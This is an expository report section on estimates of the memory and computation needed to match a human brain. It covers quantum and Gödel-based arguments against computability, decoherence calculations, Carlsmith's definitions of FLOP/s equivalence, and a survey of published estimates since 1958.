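The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used a language model to estimate how much an adult brain stores. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Byrnes guessed that it could be squeezed into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it knows about 100 times as much as any person about the subjects it covers, from grammar to celebrity gossip. A person's share of this kind of knowledge would then take up about 1 gigabyte. Brain scans and injuries suggest to Byrnes that roughly 10% of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge, so:

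1 gigabyte / 0.1 = 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex

This is about 10^11 bits, or only 0.001 bits for each of 10^14 synapses. The figure of 100 gigabytes for GPT-3 is reasonable, since 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter would give 44 to 79 gigabytes. The other two inputs are much less certain. If GPT-3 knew only ten times as much as a person, the estimate for the cortex would rise to 100 gigabytes. Byrnes later considered that figure and thought it would make little difference to the argument.

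Critics objected that Byrnes had assumed the conclusion, because GPT-3 could not do everything a person does with language. Newer models can do far more, which weakens this objection, but many also have more parameters.

A better objection is that spare capacity may help a brain learn. In machine learning, larger networks usually learn more from each example. AI companies have had plenty of text but limited memory on their chips, so it makes sense to train fairly small models on a lot of data. A child has far less data but plenty of synapses. The extra synapses might hold faint traces of many possible explanations for an event, most of which turn out to be wrong. What the child ends up knowing could then take little storage, even if learning it required a large network.

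Byrnes accepted the distinction between capacity and useful content, but doubted that learning could require a thousand times as much space as the knowledge itself. If a network can be compressed that much, he argued, there is probably a way to train the compressed version directly. This may be true, but nobody has shown that the software it depends on can learn as efficiently as a person. Byrnes's objection also matters after training, because a machine that matches a brain has to keep learning new tasks.

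### How much memory a machine would need

The table compares these estimates with the memory of an AI chip, using the previous section's round figure of 0.3 terabytes.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits | Storage | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's memory tests | 3 × 10^9 | 0.4 gigabytes | 1 |
| Byrnes's comparison with GPT-3 | 10^11 | About 10 gigabytes | 1 |
| Associative-memory models, 3 × 10^14 synapses | 4 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 | 5 to 26 terabytes | About 20 to 90 |
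| Spine sizes, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 | 59 to 590 terabytes | About 200 to 2,000 |
| Von Neumann's lifetime of signals | 2.8 × 10^20 | 35 million terabytes | More than 100 million |

A simulation that copies every synapse needs more memory than estimates based on spine size, because it also has to record which neuron each synapse leads to. Storing the full address of one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, compared with fewer than 5 for the synapse's strength. This is why the simulation in the previous section filled 4,000 chips, even though it stored addresses more compactly.

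A machine that only has to match what a brain can do might need much less memory. Byrnes concluded that a single gaming computer from 2023 probably had enough. Its graphics card could read 10 gigabytes about 100 times a second, and a chip that reads 20 terabytes per second could read that much 2,000 times a second. But if learning as quickly as a person requires most of the brain's spare capacity, the machine might need hundreds of chips to acquire knowledge that would fit on one.

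## Claims that the brain uses quantum or non-computable processes

Every estimate so far assumes that a fast enough ordinary computer could do what a brain does. People who reject this assumption usually appeal to quantum mechanics, a theorem in mathematical logic, or both, and their claims would have very different implications for F.

The mildest claim is that quantum effects occur in the brain. This is true, since all chemistry depends on quantum mechanics and cells in the retina can respond to a single photon. But a program can usually represent such an effect with an ordinary number, such as the probability that a photon triggers a response, so the effect need not raise estimates of the brain's computational capacity.

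Some researchers propose that the brain works as a quantum computer. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a superposition, or combination, of 0 and 1. Qubits can also be entangled, which means that nobody can fully describe one without the others. An ordinary computer can simulate qubits, but the general method tracks 2^n numbers for n qubits, or about 10^18 numbers for 60 qubits. If the brain relied on many entangled qubits, F could therefore be enormous.

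The most radical claim is that the brain does something no computer can do, however fast it is. If this were true of a task that F has to cover, no number of FLOP/s would be enough. Even if the brain used quantum computing, that alone would not make the claim true, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can calculate anything a quantum computer can.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

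The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the best-known argument for non-computable thought in 1961, and Roger Penrose revived it in 1989. It uses a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Each formal system corresponds to a computer program that lists its theorems. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system with a moderate amount of arithmetic has at least one true statement it cannot prove. This statement, the system's Gödel sentence, amounts to "This sentence has no proof in the system."

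Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, gives a compact version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Take all the mathematical statements that a mathematician accepts, including the usual axioms of arithmetic, and everything that follows from them.
2. Suppose that the mathematician's mind is equivalent to a computer program. Then some formal system produces this whole collection.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the system has a true Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.
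4. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning, sees that the sentence is true, and accepts it.
5. The sentence is therefore in the collection after all, which contradicts step 3. So the mind is not equivalent to a program.

Adding the missing sentence to the program does not help, because the enlarged program has a new Gödel sentence.

The standard reply is that step 4 fails. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, because in standard logic an inconsistent system can prove anything. The mathematician can see only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To accept the sentence itself, mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if mathematicians are such systems, they cannot prove theirs.

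Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept any statement. But a contradiction could go unnoticed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives the example of Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for 11 years before anyone showed that it was wrong.

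In 1994 Penrose offered a new version of his argument. He supposed that a formal system M captures a mathematician's reasoning. The mathematician, who knows that this reasoning is sound, concludes that M is sound too, and that it stays sound with the added assumption "I am M". The mathematician can then see that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true, although that system cannot prove it. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument still relies on people knowing that they are sound, and argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Penrose replied that his argument concerns only "unassailable" truths, so everyday errors don't affect it, but critics found the term vague.

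Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem. He held that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes later results. William Reinhardt showed that an ideal mathematician could be a computer program without contradiction, even under generous assumptions about what the mathematician knows. Timothy Carlson showed that the mathematician could also know that they are a program. A contradiction arises only if the mathematician knows which program they are. Gödel had already described the possibility of a mind equivalent to a machine that is "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

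Even a successful argument of this kind would have little bearing on F, because it concerns an idealised mind with unlimited time. Koellner's ideal mathematician, for example, knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. F only has to cover tasks that ordinary people finish in hours or weeks, and nobody has identified such a task that depends on seeing the truth of one's own Gödel sentence.

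### What the AI proofs of 2026 add

Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

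AI models running on ordinary digital chips have produced original ideas about problems that had defeated experts, so producing such ideas does not require non-computable physics. This is strong evidence against the claim, as Penrose is commonly read, that computers lack the insight to do new mathematics.

It does not refute the argument from Gödel's theorem. A proof that Lean has checked is a theorem of a formal system, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that machines could produce those. Their argument concerns the Gödel sentence of a machine's own system, which that system cannot prove. A computer can still prove the Gödel sentence of a weaker system. The consistency of basic arithmetic, for example, is a theorem of second-order arithmetic, a stronger system. People who accept a Gödel sentence may likewise be relying on a stronger system whose consistency they take for granted.

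Koellner used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, to show how hard it can be to judge consistency. Adding the hypothesis to the axioms of arithmetic gives a consistent system only if the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 2018. An AI-assisted proof settled the question in November 2026. A machine thus helped to establish that this system is consistent, which is the kind of judgement that Lucas and Penrose thought set minds apart. Their argument needs much more than one such case, because the ideal mathematician must be able to judge every system.

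### Quantum states in microtubules

Penrose concluded that consciousness must depend on physics that no computer can reproduce, and he looked for that physics in how quantum superpositions end. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process happens in microtubules, hollow tubes 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls consist of 13 columns of tubulin, a protein that can switch between shapes.

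According to the theory, many tubulins enter a superposition of two shapes at once. Penrose proposed that gravity makes such a superposition unstable, so it collapses by itself, and sooner if it involves more tubulins. *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* adds that proteins attached to the microtubules tune, or "orchestrate", the process, which gives the theory its short name, Orch OR. The collapse is supposed to supply the non-computable step. In one calculation, a superposition that collapses after half a second needs a billion tubulins, spread over about 1,000 neurons if a tenth of each neuron's tubulin takes part.

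The superposition has to last until gravity ends it. In a warm, wet cell, ions and water molecules constantly collide with the particles around them, and a collision can carry away information about a particle's position. This destroys the superposition even if the collision hardly changes the particle's motion. The process is called decoherence.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long quantum superpositions in the brain would last. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the membrane. A collision involving any one of them would end the superposition, so it would last only about 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling boundary between differently polarised stretches of the tube, with a charge of about a thousand electrons.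 If the kink were in two places at once, the electric field of a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in about 10^-13 seconds. The kink would take millions of times longer, about 5 × 10^-7 seconds, to cross a short microtubule.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but replied that Orch OR does not involve kinks. They changed the calculation to treat tubulin as a dipole, with separated positive and negative charges, instead of a net charge, and to account for how the surrounding fluid weakens electric fields. They also changed the assumed distance between the two superposed states from the width of a microtubule to the width of an atomic nucleus.

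| Superposition | Who calculated it | Lifetime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| A kink in two places on a microtubule | Tegmark | 10^-13 |
| Tubulin in two shapes | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| The same, shielded by a gel of the protein actin | Hagan and colleagues | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |

Most of the increase from 10^-13 seconds comes from the smaller separation, which lengthens the time by a factor of about ten million. That separation is hard to reconcile with the theory's own description of tubulin, in which a change of shape moves the protein by about a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves. This distance is 0.2 nanometres, roughly 100,000 times the width of a nucleus. Using 0.2 nanometres as the separation in the formula that Hagan and colleagues used would cut the unshielded lifetime to about 10^-10 to 10^-9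 seconds.

They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experiments show. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to their corrected formula, so their longer lifetimes are no more reliable than Tegmark's short one. Even with shielding, the lifetimes they calculated are shorter than the half second in the example above, although a larger group of tubulins would not have to stay coherent as long.

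Other reviewers have mostly been critical of Orch OR. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber found it incompatible with decoherence, but did not accept that Tegmark had ruled out every kind of quantum processing in the brain. *Quantum Biotechnology* (2021) says the theory has not gained significant support. According to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), the theory's defenders argue that quantum effects may occur only in microtubules with a suitable geometry.

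A quantum theory of mind need not involve quantum computing. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, a different paper with the same title as Tegmark's, proposes that thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects, but accepts that decoherence destroys the effects quantum computers use. If decoherence does destroy them, the theory gives no reason to include in F the computation needed to simulate a quantum computer.

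### Counting the states of microtubules

Microtubules could also process information without quantum computing, and Jack Tuszynski, one of the defenders of Orch OR, has estimated how much. Tuszynski (2006) put the capacity of one microtubule at about 100 kilobytes and that of a neuron at about a gigabyte, which implies 10,000 microtubules per neuron. With 10 billion neurons whose microtubules change state about once a nanosecond, the total is:

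10^10 × 10^9 bytes × 10^9 changes per second = 10^28 FLOP/s

This estimate counts one FLOP each time a byte changes, whether or not the change affects anything the brain does, a weakness it shares with the estimates that count every protein in a cell. Tuszynski called the result conservative, but if each operation erased just one bit, the Landauer limit implies that the brain would need at least about 30 megawatts, 1.5 million times the 20 watts it uses. The microtubules could change state this often only if almost none of the changes erased information, and then it would be unclear why each change should count as a useful operation.

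### Qubits in atomic nuclei

In *Quantum Cognition*, Fisher (2015) looked for the part of a cell where quantum states would last longest. Atomic nuclei are a good candidate because their spin, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets, interacts only weakly with its surroundings. Nuclei with a spin of one-half are the best protected because electric fields do not disturb them. Among the common elements and ions in living things, only hydrogen and phosphorus have such nuclei.

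Fisher proposed the following steps. An enzyme splits a molecule containing two phosphorus atoms into two phosphate ions whose nuclear spins are entangled. The ions join with calcium to form Posner molecules, which each contain nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Some of these enter neurons. When two meet, their spins affect whether they bind. Bound molecules break up more easily, and the calcium they release makes the neuron more likely to release neurotransmitter. Entangled molecules in different neurons could therefore make those neurons fire in related patterns.

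The phosphorus spins in a Posner molecule could last a long time because the molecule tumbles about 10^11 times a second, which averages out most of the magnetic disturbance from nearby water. The disturbance alone would turn the spins about 10^3 times a second. Fisher's estimate of their lifetime is:

10^11 / (10^3)² = 10^5 seconds, or about a day

This proposal avoids the very short lifetimes that Tegmark calculated. Tegmark also argued that any quantum system in the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. But a quantum computer loses its superposition when someone reads the answer, so this objection does not rule out a calculation that finishes before the system communicates with neurons.

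Every step of Fisher's proposal has to work inside a living brain. Experiments have found evidence of Posner molecules in artificial body fluids, and Fisher thought they were probably present in real ones. The entangling enzyme reaction and the spin-dependent binding come from simple theoretical models. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (Adams and Petruccione, 2025) compares the idea with Bruce Kane's design for a quantum computer, which stores qubits in phosphorus nuclei embedded in silicon. Engineers have found that design hard to build even though they can choose the materials and control the conditions.

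There is some indirect evidence that nuclear spin can affect the brain. *Testing the Brain Wave Hypothesis* (2024) cites tests of four isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas. The isotopes have almost the same chemistry but differ in nuclear spin, and they also differed in anaesthetic effect. If spin caused that difference, the result would show that a quantum property of nuclei affects the brain, but not that the brain uses this property to compute.

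If Fisher is right, the effect on F depends on how many molecules are entangled together. Each Posner molecule has six phosphorus spins, so ten fully entangled molecules would contain 60 qubits. Storing a general state of 60 qubits at 16 bytes per number would take about 18 million terabytes, more than 3,000 times the fast memory of El Capitan. Separate entangled pairs would take far less computation to simulate. No one has yet identified a task that people do well because their brains use entanglement. People are also very slow at factoring large numbers, one of the tasks for which quantum computers have the clearest advantage.

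### An argument from the size of experience

Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, argues that conscious experience contains more information than the brain can store. Knight first estimates how many bits describe everything a person can sense at one moment, and gets about 200,000 for all the senses together. People can distinguish about 15 such moments a second. Each experience also depends on earlier ones, since red wine tastes surprising if the last sip was white. Knight concludes that specifying a conscious state requires the whole sequence of moments that led up to it. Over 100 years, or 3.16 × 10^9 seconds, this comes to:

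15 × 200,000 × 3.16 × 10^9 ≈ 9.5 × 10^15 bits

For the brain's capacity, Knight multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and by the 4.7 bits per synapse estimated from spine sizes:

8.6 × 10^10 × 7,000 × 4.7 ≈ 2.8 × 10^15 bits

The first number is 3.4 times the second, but the argument fails regardless of the arithmetic, because something can depend on its whole history without storing that history. A bank balance depends on every deposit and withdrawal since the account opened, yet it takes only a few digits to record. Knight's total would be right only if every different past produced a different present experience, and it is very unlikely that anyone could tell from a person's experience today what they felt in one particular fifteenth of a second thirty years ago. In Landauer's memory tests, people retained about 2 bits per second, while Knight's calculation requires 3 million.

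The result is also sensitive to rounding and to Knight's assumptions. The figures for the separate senses add up to about 175,000 bits, which Knight rounds up to 200,000, and the calculation assumes 15 new experiences a second even during sleep. Using the unrounded sum and 16 waking hours a day reduces the ratio from 3.4 to 2. Touch accounts for 150,000 of the bits because Knight counts all 15,000 patches of skin again for each experience, although most of them feel the same as they did a fifteenth of a second earlier. If only a tenth of the patches changed each time, the total would fall to about half of Knight's figure for the brain's capacity.

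Knight suggests three explanations for the apparent shortfall: the brain does not produce all of consciousness, it uses non-classical processes such as quantum computing, or estimates of its storage are too low. Quantum storage would not obviously help, because a receiver can't reliably retrieve more than n bits from n qubits without already sharing entanglement with the sender. A 3.4-fold shortfall would also be weak evidence for new physics, because estimates of the number of synapses alone differ by a factor of ten.

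## Whether operations per second can measure a brain

Even if an ordinary computer can do everything a brain does, a figure such as 10^15 FLOP/s is ambiguous until we define what it means for a computer to match a brain. Carlsmith groups the possible definitions of "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" into four categories and finds problems with all of them. One of his tests, suggested by Paul Christiano, is to apply each definition to a computer we understand. A good definition should give the number of FLOP/s the computer actually performs, which is about 10^14 for NVIDIA's V100 chip.

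### Four meanings of "equivalent"

The broadest meaning is the least computation needed to do the same tasks by any method. Studying the brain cannot reveal this minimum, just as studying the bridge cannot reveal the fewest bricks needed. The definition also fails Christiano's test. Suppose a V100 adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time, which takes 999,999 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations, so this definition would count the whole job as three FLOP.

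Another option is to require the computer to work in a brain-like way. This excludes such shortcuts and makes neuroscience more relevant, but it requires a standard for how brain-like is enough. A program could divide its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, but work completely differently from the brain within each half. Nick Beckstead suggested requiring every state of the program to correspond to a state of the brain, and every step to a change between brain states. That would exclude such a program, but it leaves open how exact the match must be and which steps count as basic.

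Carlsmith's most detailed probabilities are for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain. They imply a 75% chance that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to run such a model. He admits this standard is somewhat arbitrary and thinks modelling every neuron may well be unnecessary.

Forecasters may care more about systems that people could find through training or engineering. Carlsmith's preferred version of this idea is the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to match the brain will use. But that figure depends on future training methods, data and research as well as on the brain. If engineers matched human performance with one model and later found another that needed half the computation, the first model's figure would still reflect their earlier methods.

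The remaining approach treats the brain like an engineered computer and counts its operations per second. But an operation has no fixed size. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, so the count depends on which events we include. Converting those events to FLOP then requires deciding how much detail a model needs, which is the same problem as in the mechanistic method.

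Carlsmith finds one version of this approach promising. It measures a machine by the FLOP/s that would be enough for any useful task a perfect programmer could make the machine perform. This gives the right answer for a V100, since even a perfect programmer cannot get more than about 10^14 FLOP/s from it. But it is unclear what would count as programming a brain. Teaching can only use the brain's existing ways of learning, while changing its cells directly might turn it into a different machine.

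### Estimating a chip as if it were a brain

The V100 also provides a test of the methods used to estimate F. As mentioned earlier, counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip performs. The limit method gives an even higher figure. The chip uses 300 watts, so at room temperature the Landauer limit allows:

300 / (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 10^23 bit erasures per second

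This is a correct upper limit, but it is a billion times the number of FLOP/s.

We cannot correct estimates of the brain by dividing them by the same factor of 200,000. That would reduce the central estimate of 2 × 10^15 to 10^10 FLOP/s, about what an image classifier needs to label ten pictures a second. A transistor in a digital chip is a simple switch, while a neuron has thousands of inputs, so there is no reason to expect estimates for the two to be wrong by the same factor. Carlsmith does not see how anyone could get from 2 × 10^19 to 10^14 without knowing how the chip processes information.

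The MOS 6502, a processor from 1975, is simple enough to study in full. *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Cox, 2011) describes how three people removed the casings of several chips with sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. They simulated the transistors in software, together with a second chip that produced the television picture, and ran Atari games on the simulation.

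The original processor ran at a million clock ticks per second. Carlsmith cites a faster version of the simulation that simulated about a thousand ticks per second on a computer running at about a billion. It was therefore only about a thousand times slower than the original chip, but each simulated tick took about a million ticks of the newer computer's clock.

| What to count for the 6502 | Number per second |
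|---|---|
| Additions of 8-bit numbers the chip can perform | At most 5 × 10^5 |
| One operation per transistor per tick | 3.5 × 10^9 |
| Clock ticks needed to simulate the transistors in real time | 10^12 |

The first row follows because every 6502 instruction takes at least two clock ticks. Counting transistors gives a figure at least 7,000 times higher than the number of additions the chip performs, but nearly 300 times lower than the number of clock ticks this simulation would need. The 6502 has no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, so its hardware literally performs zero FLOP/s.

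Carlsmith uses the same chip, the 6502, to show that "the brain's algorithm" is also an imprecise standard. A program that plays *Donkey Kong* "the way the 6502 does" might simulate each transistor, simulate the logic gates that groups of transistors form, or replace the whole adding circuit with a different one. Each choice takes a different amount of computation.

### Neuroscience methods applied to the 6502

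Experiments might reveal which level of detail matters. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502 microprocessor while it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor and disable any one, which nobody can do with the neurons of a human brain.

The researchers first used a program to sort the chip's transistors by their connections. It produced several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. They then disabled transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and losing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but no transistor is specialized for *Donkey Kong* or any other game.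 Each does a small part of some simple job, such as adding, that many programs need.

Recordings from the chip were misleading too. How often some transistors switched on depended on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

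Jonas and Kording also used six signals to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran *Space Invaders*. Some of these signals closely followed the chip's clock or its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the processor, but they do not explain how it runs a game, and a model with only six variables could not run one. Similarly, a few variables may not be able to replace thousands of neurons, even if the neurons' activity tends to rise and fall together.

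Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. The games they ran on the chip also used many of its functions at once, and they thought disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. In other ways, the chip should have been easier to study than a brain, because it has no randomness, far fewer parts and only one kind of transistor.

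The simulation of the chip worked. Building it required knowing only the wiring and how a transistor behaves, but running it took a lot of computation. Someone who knows that a group of transistors forms an adder can replace the group with one instruction. Nobody understands most brain circuits that well, so an estimate based on synaptic events could be far higher than the brain's tasks require.

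An estimate based on synaptic events could also be too low. The simulated 6502 ran the games, which showed that copying its transistors was enough, but no model based on synaptic events has matched a brain. Brains may also allow less simplification than chips do. Rosa Cao, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, pointed out that digital computers get their speed and reliability by ignoring much of what happens inside them. Their computation depends only on whether each voltage is above or below a threshold. Engineers design chips this way, but nothing required evolution to keep the brain's computation separate from its physical details.

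### What the measure leaves out

An operation count does not specify how precise each operation must be. Suppose a synaptic weight of 1 grows by 0.0001 each time a spike arrives. It should reach 2 after 10,000 spikes, but in the usual 16-bit format the computer rounds each sum back to 1, so the weight never changes. Slow learning may therefore need more precise numbers than transmitting a signal does. For this reason, AI engineers often keep a more precise copy of each weight. Meeting the central estimate would take half of one Rubin chip at its 16-bit peak speed, but about 15 chips at 32 bits.

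Including memory and communication can change the comparison even more. The table uses the central estimate for arithmetic, one byte of memory per synapse, and Christiano's rough figures, which Carlsmith did not check, for how much information the brain moves.

| Resource | Brain | One V100 | V100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^14 FLOP/s | 20 |
| Memory | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^10 bytes | About 3,000 to 30,000 |
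| Communication over short distances | 10^11 bytes per second | 10^12 bytes per second | Less than 1 |
| Communication across the brain or between chips | 10^9 bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 bytes per second | Less than 1 |

Christiano gave some weight to the idea that computers that can move similar amounts of information probably have similar computing power. On these figures, the V100 can move more information than the brain, so this would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain. But the same argument based on memory would suggest at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the combined speed of 3,000 V100s.

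A computer simulating the brain would also need far more bandwidth than the table suggests. Reading synapses at the 360 terabytes per second calculated earlier would take the memory bandwidth of 360 V100s, even though 20 could do the arithmetic.

A computer can also use memory to avoid arithmetic. Two 8-bit numbers can form only 65,536 pairs, so a computer can store every product in a table of about 130 kilobytes and look up each answer instead of multiplying. In principle, a large enough table could replace any program with a fixed number of possible inputs. For a picture of 50 by 50 pixels, each either black or white, the table would need about 10^752 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Carlsmith excludes tables this large by assuming that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant. Between these extremes, F depends partly on how much memory the machine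 has.

Analogue processes are hard to express in FLOP/s. The voltage across a neuron's membrane changes smoothly, but a digital computer has to calculate it in steps. Making the steps a thousand times shorter multiplies the required FLOP/s by a thousand, even though the neuron is the same, because the computer is tracking the voltage more closely. An analogue machine could avoid these steps by letting currents add up and voltages change on their own, so one that matched a brain might perform no floating-point operations.

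### Why FLOP/s is still useful

Carlsmith chose FLOP/s mainly because a colleague researching the training of AI systems needed estimates in that unit. The unit also makes very different digital systems easier to compare. Anyone with a full description of a neural network can count its operations without running it, and the count is the same on a laptop and a supercomputer that follow the same steps. The amount of data that has to move between chips depends much more on the hardware and on how engineers divide up the work.

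A digital computer also has to perform whatever operations its program requires. If a program needs 10^15 FLOP for each second of behaviour, a chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s will take at least ten seconds to produce that second, however much memory it has. A chip whose FLOP/s rating is too low for a particular program therefore cannot run it in real time, though a high rating does not guarantee that it can.

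## Published estimates since 1958 and their use in AI forecasts

According to AI Impacts, published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Von Neumann's 1958 figure is lower, though it is in bits. Most estimates come from multiplying the number of synaptic events per second by some amount of computation per event.

Carlsmith collects these estimates, as does Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. They include estimates by Merkle, the engineer Carver Mead, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, Bostrom, Kurzweil, the computer scientist Alan Dix and the physicist Max Tegmark. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers made a more elaborate estimate in 2015 that includes computation in the dendrites. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives the table's highest figure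 from 2025, which is larger than the paper's other result, described earlier.

| Year | Source | Unit counted | Assumed spikes or signals per second | Estimate per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Von Neumann | Bits received by neurons | 14 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 1989 | Merkle | Synaptic operations | 10 | 10^16 |
| 1990 | Mead | "Complex operations" at synapses | 10 | 10^16 |
| 1996 | Freitas | Bits | 10 | 10^14 |
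| 1998 | Bostrom | Operations, with 5 bits per signal | 100 | 10^17 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Calculations at connections | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil (upper estimate) | Calculations, 1,000 per synaptic event | 200 | 10^19 |
| 2005 | Dix | Synaptic operations | 100 | 10^16 |
| 2015 | Dettmers | FLOP, including dendrites | Not a single rate | 10^21 |
| 2017 | Tegmark | FLOP, one per synaptic event | 1 | 10^15 |
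| 2020 | Carlsmith | FLOP | 0.1 to 1 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| 2025 | *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | FLOP, inferred from storage | None | 6.2 × 10^18 |

### Why the agreement is weak evidence

Merkle, Mead, Kurzweil and Dix all published figures of 1 or 2 × 10^16, but these are not independent measurements. As Carlsmith points out, such estimates differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates, so if the basic method they share is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

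The assumed firing rates are also too high. Of the seven estimates in the next table, only Tegmark's uses a rate below the 3.1 Hz limit from Lennie's energy budget. The last column combines each estimate's synapse count with the central estimate's rate of 0.3 Hz.

| Source | Synapses | Published rate (Hz) | Events per second at that rate | Events per second at 0.3 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^14 |
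| Mead | 10^16 | 10 | 10^17 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Freitas | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Dix | 10^14 | 100 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 |

Merkle and Dix agree on 10^16 only because Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses and Dix assumed a firing rate ten times as high. With the same firing rate, their results differ by a factor of ten. Mead and Freitas used synapse counts outside the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15. At a firing rate of 0.3 Hz, the other five estimates fall between 3 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^14 synaptic events per second. This range is narrower than the published one, but it still depends on the choice of 0.3 Hz and on how much computation each event needs.

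Some of the figures contain mistakes or depend heavily on choices that are not apparent from the result. Mead's synapse count and firing rate multiply to 10^17, but the published result is 10^16. Freitas converted 10^14 bits per second into about 10^12 FLOP/s by dividing by 64, because large supercomputers used 64-bit numbers. Dividing by 8 would have given eight times as many operations per second for the same brain.

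Surveys sometimes report different figures for the same estimate. Carlsmith lists both Thagard's protein count and Tuszynski's microtubule estimate as 10^21 per second, while the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 report lists them as 10^23 and 10^28. AI Impacts reprints the 2008 list but warns that it has not reviewed the estimates and that some do not look credible.

Kurzweil's estimates alone range from 10^14 to 10^19. The highest is for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, and includes 1,000 calculations per synaptic event for interactions in the dendrites. For one of the lowest, in 2012, he treated the neocortex as a collection of "pattern recognisers", each needing 3,000 calculations a hundred times a second. The IBM researchers who simulated a cat-sized cortex in 2009 estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s,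 but one of them, Dharmendra Modha, gave a journalist a figure of 4 × 10^16.

### The estimate of 6 × 10^18

The larger figure in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* does not come from counting spikes. Its authors, Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo, propose that small groups of neurons store information in repeating patterns of activity. They estimate how many patterns the brain could hold, which gives a storage capacity of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes. They then assume that the brain can work through this whole store every 50 milliseconds, and that each operation uses three 64-bit numbers, or 24 bytes:

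7.48 × 10^18 / (24 × 0.05) ≈ 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s

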